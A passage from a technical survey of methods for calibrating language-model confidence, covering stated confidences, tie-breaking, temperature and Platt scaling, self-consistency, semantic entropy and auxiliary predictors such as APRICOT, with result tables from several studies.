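The stepwise area is 0.1 × 0.68 + 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.698. The linear area is 0.1 × 0.69 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.834. Nearly all of the difference comes from the line between the last two points, which implies that rejecting more of the tied answers would steadily raise accuracy from 70% to 100%. But those answers all have the same score, so their accuracy would stay at 70% until none were left.

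This error reversed the ranking of methods for Qwen3-32B. The areas, averaged over the four tasks, were:

| Score | Linear area | Stepwise area | AUROC | ECE | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0 |
| One stated number | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |
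| Average of four stated numbers | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Probability of the class label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0 |

Agreement among four answers can take very few values, and it fell from first place to last when the area under the curve was calculated without linear interpolation. The probability of the class label, which varies continuously, had the same area with or without interpolation and rose from last to third. Merdjanovska and colleagues found linear interpolation in the published code of several earlier studies, so some published rankings probably place coarse scores too high.

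### Weighting the digits by their probabilities

When the model writes "95", it has chosen the token "9" from a distribution over digits and then the token "5" from another. Merdjanovska and colleagues propose using both distributions in full. If $P_1(d)$ is the probability of digit d in the tens place and $P_2(d)$ its probability in the units place, the new score is

$$\sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P_1(d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P_2(d)$$

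Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.8 to "9" and 0.2 to "8" in the tens place, and 0.9 to "5" and 0.1 to "0" in the units place. The score is 72 + 16 + 4.5, or 92.5. Another answer for which the model also wrote "95" might score 94.1. The formula is an approximation because the units probabilities are computed only for the tens digit the model wrote. It also requires each digit to be a separate token.

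On the film review sentences, the number of distinct scores rose from 8 to 630, and reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. Over the four tasks, the stepwise area rose from 0.713 to 0.736, the highest of any method tested. The ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, so the score still needs a calibration map.

Merdjanovska and colleagues offer no fix for text-only services, which don't return the probabilities of the digits. Their results suggest a partial alternative, asking the model for two guesses, which needs only text. For Qwen3-32B, this gave a stepwise area of 0.731 and a better AUROC and ECE than the weighted digits. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose service returned no token probabilities, it lowered ECE from 0.184 to 0.131 and raised AUROC from 0.691 to 0.710.

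### Breaking ties at random

Adding a small random number to each stated confidence gives more thresholds with less computation. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method that limits how often a model's responses contain false claims. A second language model rated each claim from 0 to 1, and its ratings clustered on a few values. The researchers added noise of up to 0.01 in either direction so that a threshold could reach any target. Noise of this size can reverse the order of 0.95 and 0.96, but not of 0.90 and 0.95.

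The noise contains no information about which answers are right, but it lets the developer reject a random part of a tied group. In the film review example, the published figures imply that about 7 of the roughly 140 answers between the two thresholds are wrong, as are about 7 of the 527 answers with higher confidences. Rejecting 22 of the 140 at random would bring the expected accuracy of the remaining 645 answers to 98%, with 26% of all answers rejected.

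That is slightly better than the 28.1% needed with weighted digits. The comparison covers one target on one small dataset, and the accuracy after random rejection would vary from draw to draw. But the AUROC results also suggest that weighted digits mainly provide finer thresholds. Weighting raised AUROC only from 0.661 to 0.670, and AUROC counts ties as half, which is equivalent to breaking them at random. A text-only developer therefore loses less than the difference between 39.7% and 28.1% suggests.

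Asking for more decimal places also produces more values, but the extra digits may carry little information. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues tried this with Claude 3 Sonnet on film reviews in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (2024). By default, the model mostly used tenths. With two decimals, its confidences were spread more evenly, but the ECE after calibration was 1.8% instead of 1.0%, and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) was about the same. For two reviews shown in the paper, the stated probability of a positive review fell from 0.9 to 0.15 because the prompt asked for another decimal.

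### A stated probability for every class

That study mainly examined asking models for the full distribution over classes, which a single stated confidence doesn't give. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues prompted each model for a label, then a confidence, and finally a probability for every label. They tested Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and the open-weight model Mixtral on three tasks with 2, 6 and 60 classes.

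The probabilities in a reply should sum to 1. For both Claude models, they did in more than 95% of replies on the two smaller tasks and less often on the task with 60 classes. For Mixtral, they did in 75%, 74% and 58% of replies on the three tasks. When they don't, dividing each probability by the total makes them sum to 1.

The stated probabilities can go into temperature scaling, but an easy mistake is to treat them as logits. The softmax function then gives

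$$q_k = \frac{e^{p_k}}{e^{p_1} + \dots + e^{p_K}}$$

Each $p_k$ lies between 0 and 1, so the exponentials lie between 1 and 2.72, and the resulting distribution is much flatter than the original. Even if the model gives one class a probability of 1 and the rest 0, the top class gets only e/(e + K − 1). This is 0.73 with two classes, 0.35 with six and 0.04 with sixty.

Taking logarithms first avoids the problem, because log-probabilities can replace logits in temperature scaling. At a temperature of 1, softmax then returns the stated probabilities unchanged. Tian and colleagues had already used an equivalent formula, which raises each stated probability to a power. Zero has no logarithm, so Wang, Szarvas and colleagues add one billionth to every stated probability.

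With logarithms, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of Claude 3 Sonnet from 5.2% to 1.0% on film reviews and from 11.1% to 7.8% on the 60-class task of recognizing what a user wants from a voice assistant. The best temperature was 0.64 for film reviews and 1.67 for the 60-class task, so the model was underconfident on the first and overconfident on the second.

The comparison with the flawed method is less clear than the theory suggests. These are averages over the three tasks, with a temperature fitted for each:

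| Model | ECE, logarithms first | ECE, softmax applied to probabilities | NLL, logarithms first | NLL, softmax applied to probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 4.5% | 3.3% | 1.326 | 1.031 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4.1% | 2.6% | 1.418 | 0.893 |
| Mixtral | 5.6% | 5.9% | 1.572 | 1.102 |

Applying softmax directly gave a lower ECE for both Claude models and a lower NLL for all three models. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues still reject the method as incorrect, because it flattens the distribution and then needs a very low temperature to sharpen it again. The fitted temperatures were between 0.16 and 0.37, which would normally indicate underconfidence.

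Scaling the stated probabilities without taking logarithms probably works well partly because it limits extreme values. With 60 classes and the temperature of 0.17 fitted for Claude 2, a stated probability of 1 becomes 0.86, the highest value possible. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0 and another class a probability of 1, the NLL for that answer is about 6. With logarithms and the small added constant, it is 20.7 before scaling. Models that often write 0 and 1 benefit from such a limit. The logarithmic form is still the better default, since it can leave a calibrated distribution unchanged and its temperature has the usual meaning, but developers should limit extreme values by using a constant larger than one billionth.

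### What calibration maps achieve

Shen measured how well the standard maps correct a single stated number. The study covered eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from TruthfulQA, and stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. For each model and test, Shen used 200 questions for calibration and the rest for measurement, which were 1,271 questions from ARC and 617 from TruthfulQA.

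Shen first had to fix the order of the answer options in TruthfulQA. The correct option came first in all 817 questions in the version used, so a model that always chose the first letter would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, that strategy scored 24.8%.

Some of the results were:

| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Platt scaling | AUROC |
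|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Llama3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.519 |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

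Gemma3-1B did about as well as random guessing on ARC, but its average stated confidence was about 0.94. Temperature scaling could not lower its confidences below one half, as the last section explained. Platt scaling could, and it made the model almost perfectly calibrated. However, the model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.516), so the corrected confidence was about 0.25 for nearly every answer.

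Platt scaling is the safer choice for stated confidences. Temperature scaling had the lower ECE in six of the 22 combinations of model and test, but by at most 0.019, whereas Platt scaling had the lower ECE by more than 0.1 in six others. Platt scaling did make Qwen2.5-14B's calibration slightly worse on ARC, where the model was already well calibrated. Shen's conclusion that Platt scaling improved calibration everywhere and always beat temperature scaling therefore slightly overstates the published results.

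The larger models were better calibrated before correction because they were more accurate, not because they stated their confidence more carefully. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 in every combination, regardless of model size, and accuracy rose toward that level as the models grew. A model whose accuracy is close to its usual stated confidence will look well calibrated until it is tested on harder questions.

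Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, found the same pattern with newer commercial models. The models rated texts from 0 to 100 on 14 qualities, such as politeness, formality and hate speech. A rating counted as right if it fell within a set distance of the human rating, for instance 10 points, and the model stated how likely this was. Averages over nine datasets were:

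| Model | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, Platt scaling | Brier, temperature scaling | Brier, Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.533 | 0.256 | 0.031 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.403 | 0.251 | 0.023 | 0.258 | 0.161 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.431 | 0.212 | 0.024 | 0.251 | 0.193 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.517 | 0.225 | 0.018 | 0.250 | 0.179 |

The Brier scores after temperature scaling are all close to 0.25, which is what a constant confidence of 0.5 would give. The fitted temperatures apparently lowered most confidences to about 0.5, but the models were right less than half the time.

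Wang, Deng and Yang prefer temperature scaling. They object that Platt scaling has high Brier scores and squeezes the confidences into a narrow range near the overall accuracy. However, their own table shows lower Brier scores for Platt scaling in every case. Platt scaling does squeeze the confidences, but a Platt map with a positive slope keeps the answers in the same order, so it loses no information from the stated numbers. A narrow range is correct when those numbers hardly separate right ratings from wrong ones.

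The study also shows that filtering by a model's raw stated confidence can move an estimate further from the one obtained with human labels. GPT-5-nano rated sentences from US central bank meetings by whether they favoured higher or lower interest rates. In a regression of the bank's stance on inflation, the slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with GPT-5-nano's ratings. Keeping only the ratings with a stated confidence above 90 lowered the slope to 0.026. The example uses only 37 documents, but it is a good reason to check stated confidence against labels before filtering by it.

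### Calibrating phrases

Tian and colleagues tried two ways of assigning a probability to a phrase such as "likely". The first used a survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase meant to them. The second used the model's own accuracy on calibration questions where it used the phrase, which is histogram binning with one bin per phrase. For GPT-4 on SciQ, the ECE was 0.148 with the survey values and 0.028 with the measured accuracies. The survey measures how people interpret a phrase, which may differ from how the model uses it.

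The ordinary meaning of a confidence word hardly matters if the accuracy of the answers given with it has been measured. Lin and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3 to express five levels of confidence in words, and arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than "low" and "high".

A table of accuracies is enough for a program, but a person who reads "likely" never sees it. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, therefore correct the phrases themselves. They treat each phrase as a distribution over probabilities, because people use it for a range of values and disagree about the range. "Maybe", for example, could be a symmetric distribution centred on 0.5, with about 30% of its weight between 0.4 and 0.6. When they compute the ECE, they split each answer that uses the phrase across the bins, in proportion to the weight in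 each bin.

Their calibration map replaces some phrases with others. Let $a_k$ be the share of answers that use phrase k. The cost of replacing phrase k with phrase l is

$$C_{kl} = \frac{\text{ECE}(k \to l) - \text{ECE}}{a_k}$$

where ECE(k → l) is the error after changing every use of k to l. A negative cost means that the change improves calibration. The method then chooses what share of each phrase to change into each other phrase so that the total cost is low, with a penalty for departing too far from how often the speaker originally used each phrase. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem, since it resembles planning the cheapest way to move goods between warehouses.

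The result is advice that a person can follow, such as changing 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe". The researchers applied the method to both radiologists' reports and language models. A program applying such a rule picks the 30% at random, so the rule can make the wording less overconfident on average but cannot identify the answers that deserve more doubt.

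## Agreement among repeated answers

A developer can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, a method called self-consistency. This needs only the model's text output, but each additional answer requires another request. It can work because a model with no strong preference for one answer tends to give different answers on different attempts.

### From repeated answers to a confidence

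1. Send the question n times, in separate conversations, with a sampling temperature above zero.
2. Group the answers that mean the same.
3. Take the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the n answers as the score.
4. Repeat these steps on labelled questions and fit a calibration map that turns shares into confidences.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and returns "Canberra" five times, "It's Canberra." twice, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. The first two count as the same answer, so Canberra is the most common answer, with a share of 0.7. If the model was right on 60% of the calibration questions with that share, the corrected confidence is 0.60.

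Without the last step, agreement may be no better calibrated than a stated confidence. In *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) used the raw share of ten answers that agreed as the confidence on four multiple-choice tests. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.124 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.108 for GPT-4-Turbo. A single stated confidence gave 0.127 and 0.066, at about a tenth of the cost.

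### Grouping answers by meaning

Multiple-choice answers are easy to group, because a program only has to compare letters. For free text, researchers often use two-way entailment, which groups two answers together if each entails the other. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra." entail each other, so they belong in the same group. "Canberra" also entails "a city in Australia", but not the reverse, so those two belong in different groups. A small language model trained for this task classifies each pair. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but checking them takes much less computation than generating the answers.

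Grouping errors change the score. If the program separated "Canberra" from "It's Canberra.", the share in the example would fall from 0.7 to 0.5. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues checked the groups for 100 questions with ten answers each and found 94% accuracy (*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, 2026). Most of the errors separated different wordings of "I don't know". The grouping model also tended to separate "20" from "twenty" and to group nearby dates together, so the researchers converted numbers and dates to a standard form before grouping.

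Another approach accounts for partial similarity between answers instead of sorting them into groups. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the embeddings replace the shares. In a simple version with two answers whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. Grouping would give one share of 1 if it put the answers together, or two shares of 0.5 if it separated them. *Eigenvalue Calibration for Semantic Embeddings of Large Language Models* (Gruber, Walha and colleagues, 2026) calibrates such eigenvalues with temperature scaling.

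### Semantic entropy

The largest share ignores how the other answers are distributed. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the shares $s_1, \dots, s_m$ of all m groups:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j \log s_j$$

If ten answers split 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is 0.90. If they split 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, it is 1.23, although the largest share is 0.6 in both cases. Higher entropy means less agreement. Entropy is not a probability, so converting it to a confidence requires a calibration map, such as isotonic regression on the negative entropy.

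The extra detail in entropy sometimes helps. Lamb and colleagues tested entropy and the largest share on ten answers per question from Qwen2.5 (7B). At one fixed sampling temperature, entropy had an AUROC of 0.834 on TriviaQA and the largest share had 0.832. On SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage it is given, entropy had 0.666 and the largest share had 0.618.

### How precisely n answers measure agreement

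For an answer fixed in advance, n samples can give only n + 1 different shares, from 0/n to n/n. These shares also vary by chance. If the model gives the answer with probability s, which is the true share, the standard error of the measured share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

If a model gives a particular answer 90% of the time, an estimate of that share from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.095. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 900 samples, because halving it requires four times as many.

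| True share | Standard error with ten samples | Chance that all ten agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.126 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.095 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.069 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.031 | 90% |

Whenever all ten samples agree, the score is 1, so agreement produces ties at the top of the scale, much as stated confidence does.

The largest group's share is also biased upward, because the developer picks the group after seeing the counts. If a model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, the larger group holds 62% of ten samples on average. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) avoids this bias by fixing one answer first and counting how many of the other samples agree with it.

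The bias may partly explain why shares were less well calibrated than token probabilities in two open-weight models that Zhang and colleagues tested. For Baichuan2 (13B), the average ECE was 0.157 with shares of ten answers and 0.110 with token probabilities. For LLaMA 2 (7B), the figures were 0.332 and 0.192. In one test by Lamb and colleagues, raising the number of samples from 5 to 25 improved calibration but hardly changed AUROC. The gains in calibration were smaller after about 10 samples.

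A calibration map can correct the bias on average, but only if n stays the same. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) drew 20 samples per question from most models, 5 from DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3 from DeepSeek-R1. An answer with a true share of 0.8 appears in every sample 1% of the time with 20 samples, 33% with 5 and 51% with 3, so observed shares are not directly comparable between models with different n.

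### Smoothing zero counts

A share of 1 has an infinite logit, just like a stated confidence of 100%. Smoothing solves this by adding a small number α to each count. If c of n answers agree, the smoothed share is

$$\frac{c + \alpha}{n + 2\alpha}$$

With α = 0.5, ten out of ten becomes 0.955 and nine out of ten becomes 0.864. A hundred out of a hundred becomes 0.995, which is reasonable because a hundred matching answers are stronger evidence of agreement than ten. A fixed cap would give both unanimous results the same confidence.

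For a question with K listed options, the smoothed share of option k is $(c_k + \alpha)/(n + K\alpha)$. Smoothing matters because an option can have a count of zero by chance. An option with probability 0.05 is missing from ten samples 60% of the time. Suppose four options have counts of 8, 2, 0 and 0. At a calibration temperature of 2, the top confidence is 0.67 without smoothing, since the missing options stay at zero, and 0.49 with α = 0.5. The choice of α can matter as much as the temperature, so the developer should use the same α during calibration and afterward. Histogram binning and isotonic regression accept raw shares and need no smoothing.

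### What a share estimates

As the number of samples n grows, a group's share approaches the total probability of all the texts in the group. This total equals the model's own probability for the group's label if the samples are independent, the sampling temperature is 1, the service does not exclude unlikely tokens, and the grouping is correct. If the model reasons before answering, the share also averages over the ways the reasoning could go.

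Sampling at a temperature other than 1 changes the probability that each answer's share of the samples estimates. If a model gives two one-token labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 changes their expected shares to 0.94 and 0.06. At a temperature close to zero, nearly every answer is the same, so the score carries almost no information.

### Errors that the model repeats

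Even when measured perfectly, the share of repeated answers that agree shows only how strongly the model favours an answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* states that self-consistency "is not a correctness probability", although it tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset.

Suppose a model gives unanimous answers to 100 questions, and 10 of them are common misconceptions. A calibration map would assign a confidence of 0.90 to all 100 answers. Asking each question 1,000 times instead of ten would not help, because the model would keep repeating the misconceptions. This is probably why agreement performed so badly for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA in the tests by Tian and colleagues.

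Choosing the most common answer can lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and the same wrong answer with probability 0.6, a single answer is right 40% of the time, but the most common of 11 answers is right only 25% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting hurts small language models on most hard science problems.

To detect weakly held answers, Zhang and colleagues replaced the text of the option the model had chosen with "All other options are wrong" and asked again. If the model still picked that option, they counted the answer as firmly held. Their score multiplies this firmness by one minus the normalised entropy of the ten answers. The test takes two or three more requests. On TruthfulQA, it reduced ECE from 0.147 to 0.074 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 0.091 to 0.042 for GPT-4-Turbo. On school science questions,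 however, it raised GPT-4-Turbo's ECE from 0.067 to 0.127. The test also requires a list of options, so it does not suit open questions.

### Sampling temperature as a calibration control

A higher sampling temperature usually makes answers more varied, which lowers the share that give the most common answer. A developer might therefore look for the temperature at which these shares match the model's accuracy. For a one-token label, this is the same as temperature scaling, apart from sampling error.

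For longer answers the two differ, because the service applies the temperature to each token separately. Tempering the whole answer would mean raising the probability of every possible text to a power and dividing by the sum over all texts, which is far too many to compute. Suppose a model asked for an author's name gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Temperature 1 | Whole answer at 0.5 | Each token at 0.5 |
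|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Jones | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| John Smith | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| John Brown | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

The first token is "John" with probability 0.6 and "Mary" with probability 0.4. Two surnames are equally likely to follow "John", so each full name starting with "John" has probability 0.3, and "Mary Jones" is the most likely answer. Lowering the sampling temperature raises the probability of "John" to 0.69. Each "John" name then has a probability of about 0.35, so "Mary Jones", at no more than 0.31, is no longer the most likely answer. Temperature scaling of a classifier never changes the predicted class, but changing the sampling temperature can change the most common answer.

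Raising the temperature does not always increase diversity. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. If the first token is 1, the second is about equally likely to be 0 or 1, but if the first is 0, the second is almost certain. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the chance that the first token is 1 from 0.60 to 0.52, so the model more often starts with 0, which makes the second token predictable. The entropy of the whole text falls from 1.077 to 1.053. The effect is small, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether it matters in real language models.

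In practice, adjusting the temperature can still help. A workshop study at the ICLR 2025 conference, *Semantic Calibration of LLMs Through the Lens of Temperature Scaling*, found that a single temperature, fitted with a suitable loss, can improve calibration at the level of meaning. Lamb and colleagues published fuller results in 2026. They compared two fixed temperatures with a fitted one on three open-weight models, using ten answers per question. These are some of the calibration errors of the largest share, measured with equal-count bins:

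| Model and test | Worse fixed setting | Better fixed setting | Fitted setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B), TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B), Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Ministral (8B), Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| Ministral (8B), SQuAD | 0.081 | 0.060 | 0.104 |

Fitting the temperature helped most on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that the models often got wrong. It did not improve calibration on SQuAD, where the models were already about 95% accurate. The results do not show whether developers should raise or lower the temperature. The paper gives the fixed settings as 1.0 and 0.5. Error on the harder tests was lower at 0.5, but the fitted temperatures were all above 1, and these findings are hard to reconcile.

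A developer who receives only text cannot copy this procedure, because Lamb and colleagues fitted the temperature to the models' logits, using about 60,000 labelled examples per dataset. If the service lets users change the sampling temperature, the developer can try several settings on a calibration set. Testing four settings on 500 questions with ten answers each takes 20,000 requests. For each setting, the developer fits a calibration map and then measures the Brier score on held-out questions. The best setting has the lowest score. The map can correct shares that are generally too high or too low, so the main reason to adjust the temperature is to separate answers that would otherwise all be unanimous.

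If a service fixes or caps the sampling temperature, the developer can still fit a calibration map to the shares produced at the fixed setting, or can vary the question instead. Xie and colleagues describe methods that paraphrase the prompt, reorder its sentences or remove unimportant words, and then measure agreement among the answers. One study in their survey found that using more prompts improved calibration. The resulting shares reflect sensitivity to wording as well as the model's uncertainty, so they need their own calibration map.

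### What more samples cost

Sampling ten answers per question costs about ten times as much as sampling one, and the added cost is larger for models that write long reasoning. A calibration set of 500 questions then needs 5,000 requests. Using fewer samples saves money but makes the score coarser. With four samples, agreement was the weakest score in the comparison by Merdjanovska and colleagues once they stopped interpolating between thresholds.

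Adaptive methods stop sampling once one answer is clearly ahead. *CITE* (2026) tests whether an answer is the model's most common one, with a guarantee that holds whenever sampling stops. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, with at most 256 samples per problem, it certified the most common answer in 83% of cases for one model and 77% for another. The successful runs needed an average of 49 and 63 samples, respectively. Finding a model's most common answer can therefore take far more than ten samples on hard problems, and the certificate does not show that the answer is right.

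Access to probabilities greatly reduces the number of runs needed. In *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the model's whole distribution over final answers after each run's reasoning, instead of sampling one answer. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, their method needed 46.4% to 95.6% fewer runs than adaptive methods that saw only the answers. A text-only user would therefore need roughly 2 to 23 times as many runs for the same task. This reduction also suggests that the final answer's probabilities can be informative after reasoning, at least on multiple-choice questions.

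Pooling evidence across questions reduces the number of repeated answers needed for each one. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* records whether each repeated answer matches the model's earlier answer. One such observation is weak evidence about a single question, but observations from many questions can be combined to estimate how often answers match at each level of some other score. The method fits this relationship with isotonic regression and needs no labels. However, it calibrates the score to agreement, so a developer who wants the probability that an answer is right still needs labelled examples.

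## Confidence predicted by a second model

Stated confidence and agreement both come from the model that wrote the answer, so an error it makes every time can look safe. A developer can instead run a second model, usually a small open-weight one, that takes the question and answer as input and estimates the probability that the answer is right. The developer can read this model's logits. If $z_r$ is its logit for "right" and $z_w$ its logit for "wrong", the confidence is

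$$c = \frac{e^{z_r}}{e^{z_r} + e^{z_w}} = \sigma(z_r - z_w)$$

The difference $z_r - z_w$ is an ordinary two-class logit. It varies continuously, so ties are rare, and temperature scaling and Platt scaling work on it as usual. It provides the fine-grained score that a text-only service does not return, but it may still separate right answers from wrong ones poorly.

### Borrowing another model's probabilities

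The simplest version needs no training. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, gave 12 sets of multiple-choice questions to GPT-4 and, separately, to the open-weight Llama 2 (70B). They kept GPT-4's answers but took the confidence from Llama 2, using the probability it gave to its own answer. Llama 2 never received GPT-4's answer. Its probabilities took 1,456 distinct values, while GPT-4's stated confidences took eight and were exactly 0.9 for half the questions. The averages for GPT-4's answers were:

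| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 0.650 | 0.164 |
| Llama 2's probability | 0.657 | 0.242 |
| Stated confidence, with ties broken by Llama 2 | 0.692 | 0.173 |
| 60% stated confidence, 40% Llama 2 | 0.699 | 0.123 |

On its own, Llama 2's probability separated GPT-4's right and wrong answers barely better than eight stated values did. Its ECE was also higher, probably because Llama 2 answered only 59% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 74%, so probabilities that match Llama 2's accuracy are too low for GPT-4. Platt scaling could correct this with some labelled answers.

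Using Llama 2's probabilities only to break ties worked better. Adding 0.1% of Llama 2's probability to the stated confidence reorders only tied answers, and it raised the AUROC from 0.650 to 0.692. Random tie-breaking would not change the expected AUROC, so the gain comes from information in Llama 2's probabilities.

The method works to the extent that both models fail on the same questions. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4 was right 84% of the time and Llama 2 only 52%. Llama 2's probabilities predicted whether GPT-4's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.665 for GPT-4's stated confidence.

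*Proxy Confidence* (2026) extends the approach to agents, systems in which a language model carries out actions. It checks each action with a second model's log-probabilities, again without training.

### APRICOT

Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, train the second model for the task. Their method, APRICOT (auxiliary prediction of confidence targets), has four steps:

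1. **Collect answers.** The original model answers about 12,000 questions, and a program marks each answer by comparing it with a reference answer.
2. **Group similar questions.** A clustering algorithm groups questions with similar embeddings. One group asked how many fluid ounces there are in a quarter, a half and a whole imperial pint.
3. **Set the targets.** Every answer in a group gets the group's accuracy as its target confidence. If the model answers two of the three pint questions correctly, the target for all three is 0.67.
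4. **Train the predictor.** A small language model, DeBERTaV3, takes each question and answer as input and learns to output the target.

With $r_j$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $G_i$ the group containing question i, the training loss for that question is

$$\left(c_i - \frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{j \in G_i} r_j\right)^2$$

ECE also compares confidence with accuracy within groups of answers, but it groups the answers by confidence, which a text-only service doesn't provide. APRICOT groups them by topic instead. Lin and colleagues had set GPT-3's confidence targets in a similar way, grouping arithmetic problems by their known types.

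The tests used TriviaQA and CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. These are the results for GPT-3.5, which was right on 85% of the TriviaQA questions and 55% of the CoQA ones:

| Score | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | CoQA ECE | CoQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Predictor trained on right-or-wrong labels | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
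| APRICOT | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| APRICOT without the answer | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

APRICOT discriminated best on both tests, although the stated percentage was better calibrated on TriviaQA. On CoQA, the predictor trained on right-or-wrong labels discriminated equally well, so the group targets improved only calibration, which a calibration map might also have done.

The last row shows how well the predictor works from the question alone. On TriviaQA, leaving out GPT-3.5's answer lowered AUROC by only 0.01, so the predictor was mostly estimating how hard the question was. Including the answer helped much more on CoQA, where it is hard to judge the difficulty of a question such as "Who was killed?" from its wording.

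APRICOT's targets encourage this reliance on difficulty. Every answer in a group gets the same target, the group's accuracy, whether it is right or wrong. In a group of m questions, changing one answer from wrong to right raises the target by 1/m, which is 0.33 in a group of three and 0.05 in a group of 20. Larger groups measure accuracy more precisely, but the predictor learns less from them about individual answers.

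### Predicting correctness from features

A second model doesn't have to be a language model. Logistic regression can combine several scores $f_1, \dots, f_k$ into one confidence:

$$c = \sigma(a_1 f_1 + \dots + a_k f_k + b)$$

When the only input is a single score, this method is Platt scaling. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) computed features from repeated answers to each question and to paraphrased, reordered or shortened versions of it. For each kind of change, they counted the different meanings among the answers and measured how much the wording overlapped.

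On four question-answering datasets, the AUROC for GPT-4 was between 0.91 and 0.96, and the ECE was 0.01 or 0.02. Averaging five stated confidences already gave AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94, so the features added 0.02 to 0.05. Training used 1,000 labelled questions per dataset, and with only 250 the AUROC was 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) adds the language model's record on similar questions to the second model's inputs. The method sets aside some labelled questions for reference and finds the k nearest to each new question. The inputs to a classifier are then the language model's results on those k questions, their similarity to the new one, and any existing scores for the new answer. APRICOT trains its second model to predict accuracy on similar questions, whereas this classifier uses that accuracy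 as an input and predicts whether the particular answer is right. It can therefore learn to lower its confidence when an answer scores badly on a question that appears easy. The method consistently improved on the scores it started from, though the best type of classifier varied between tasks.

### Comparing answers from several models

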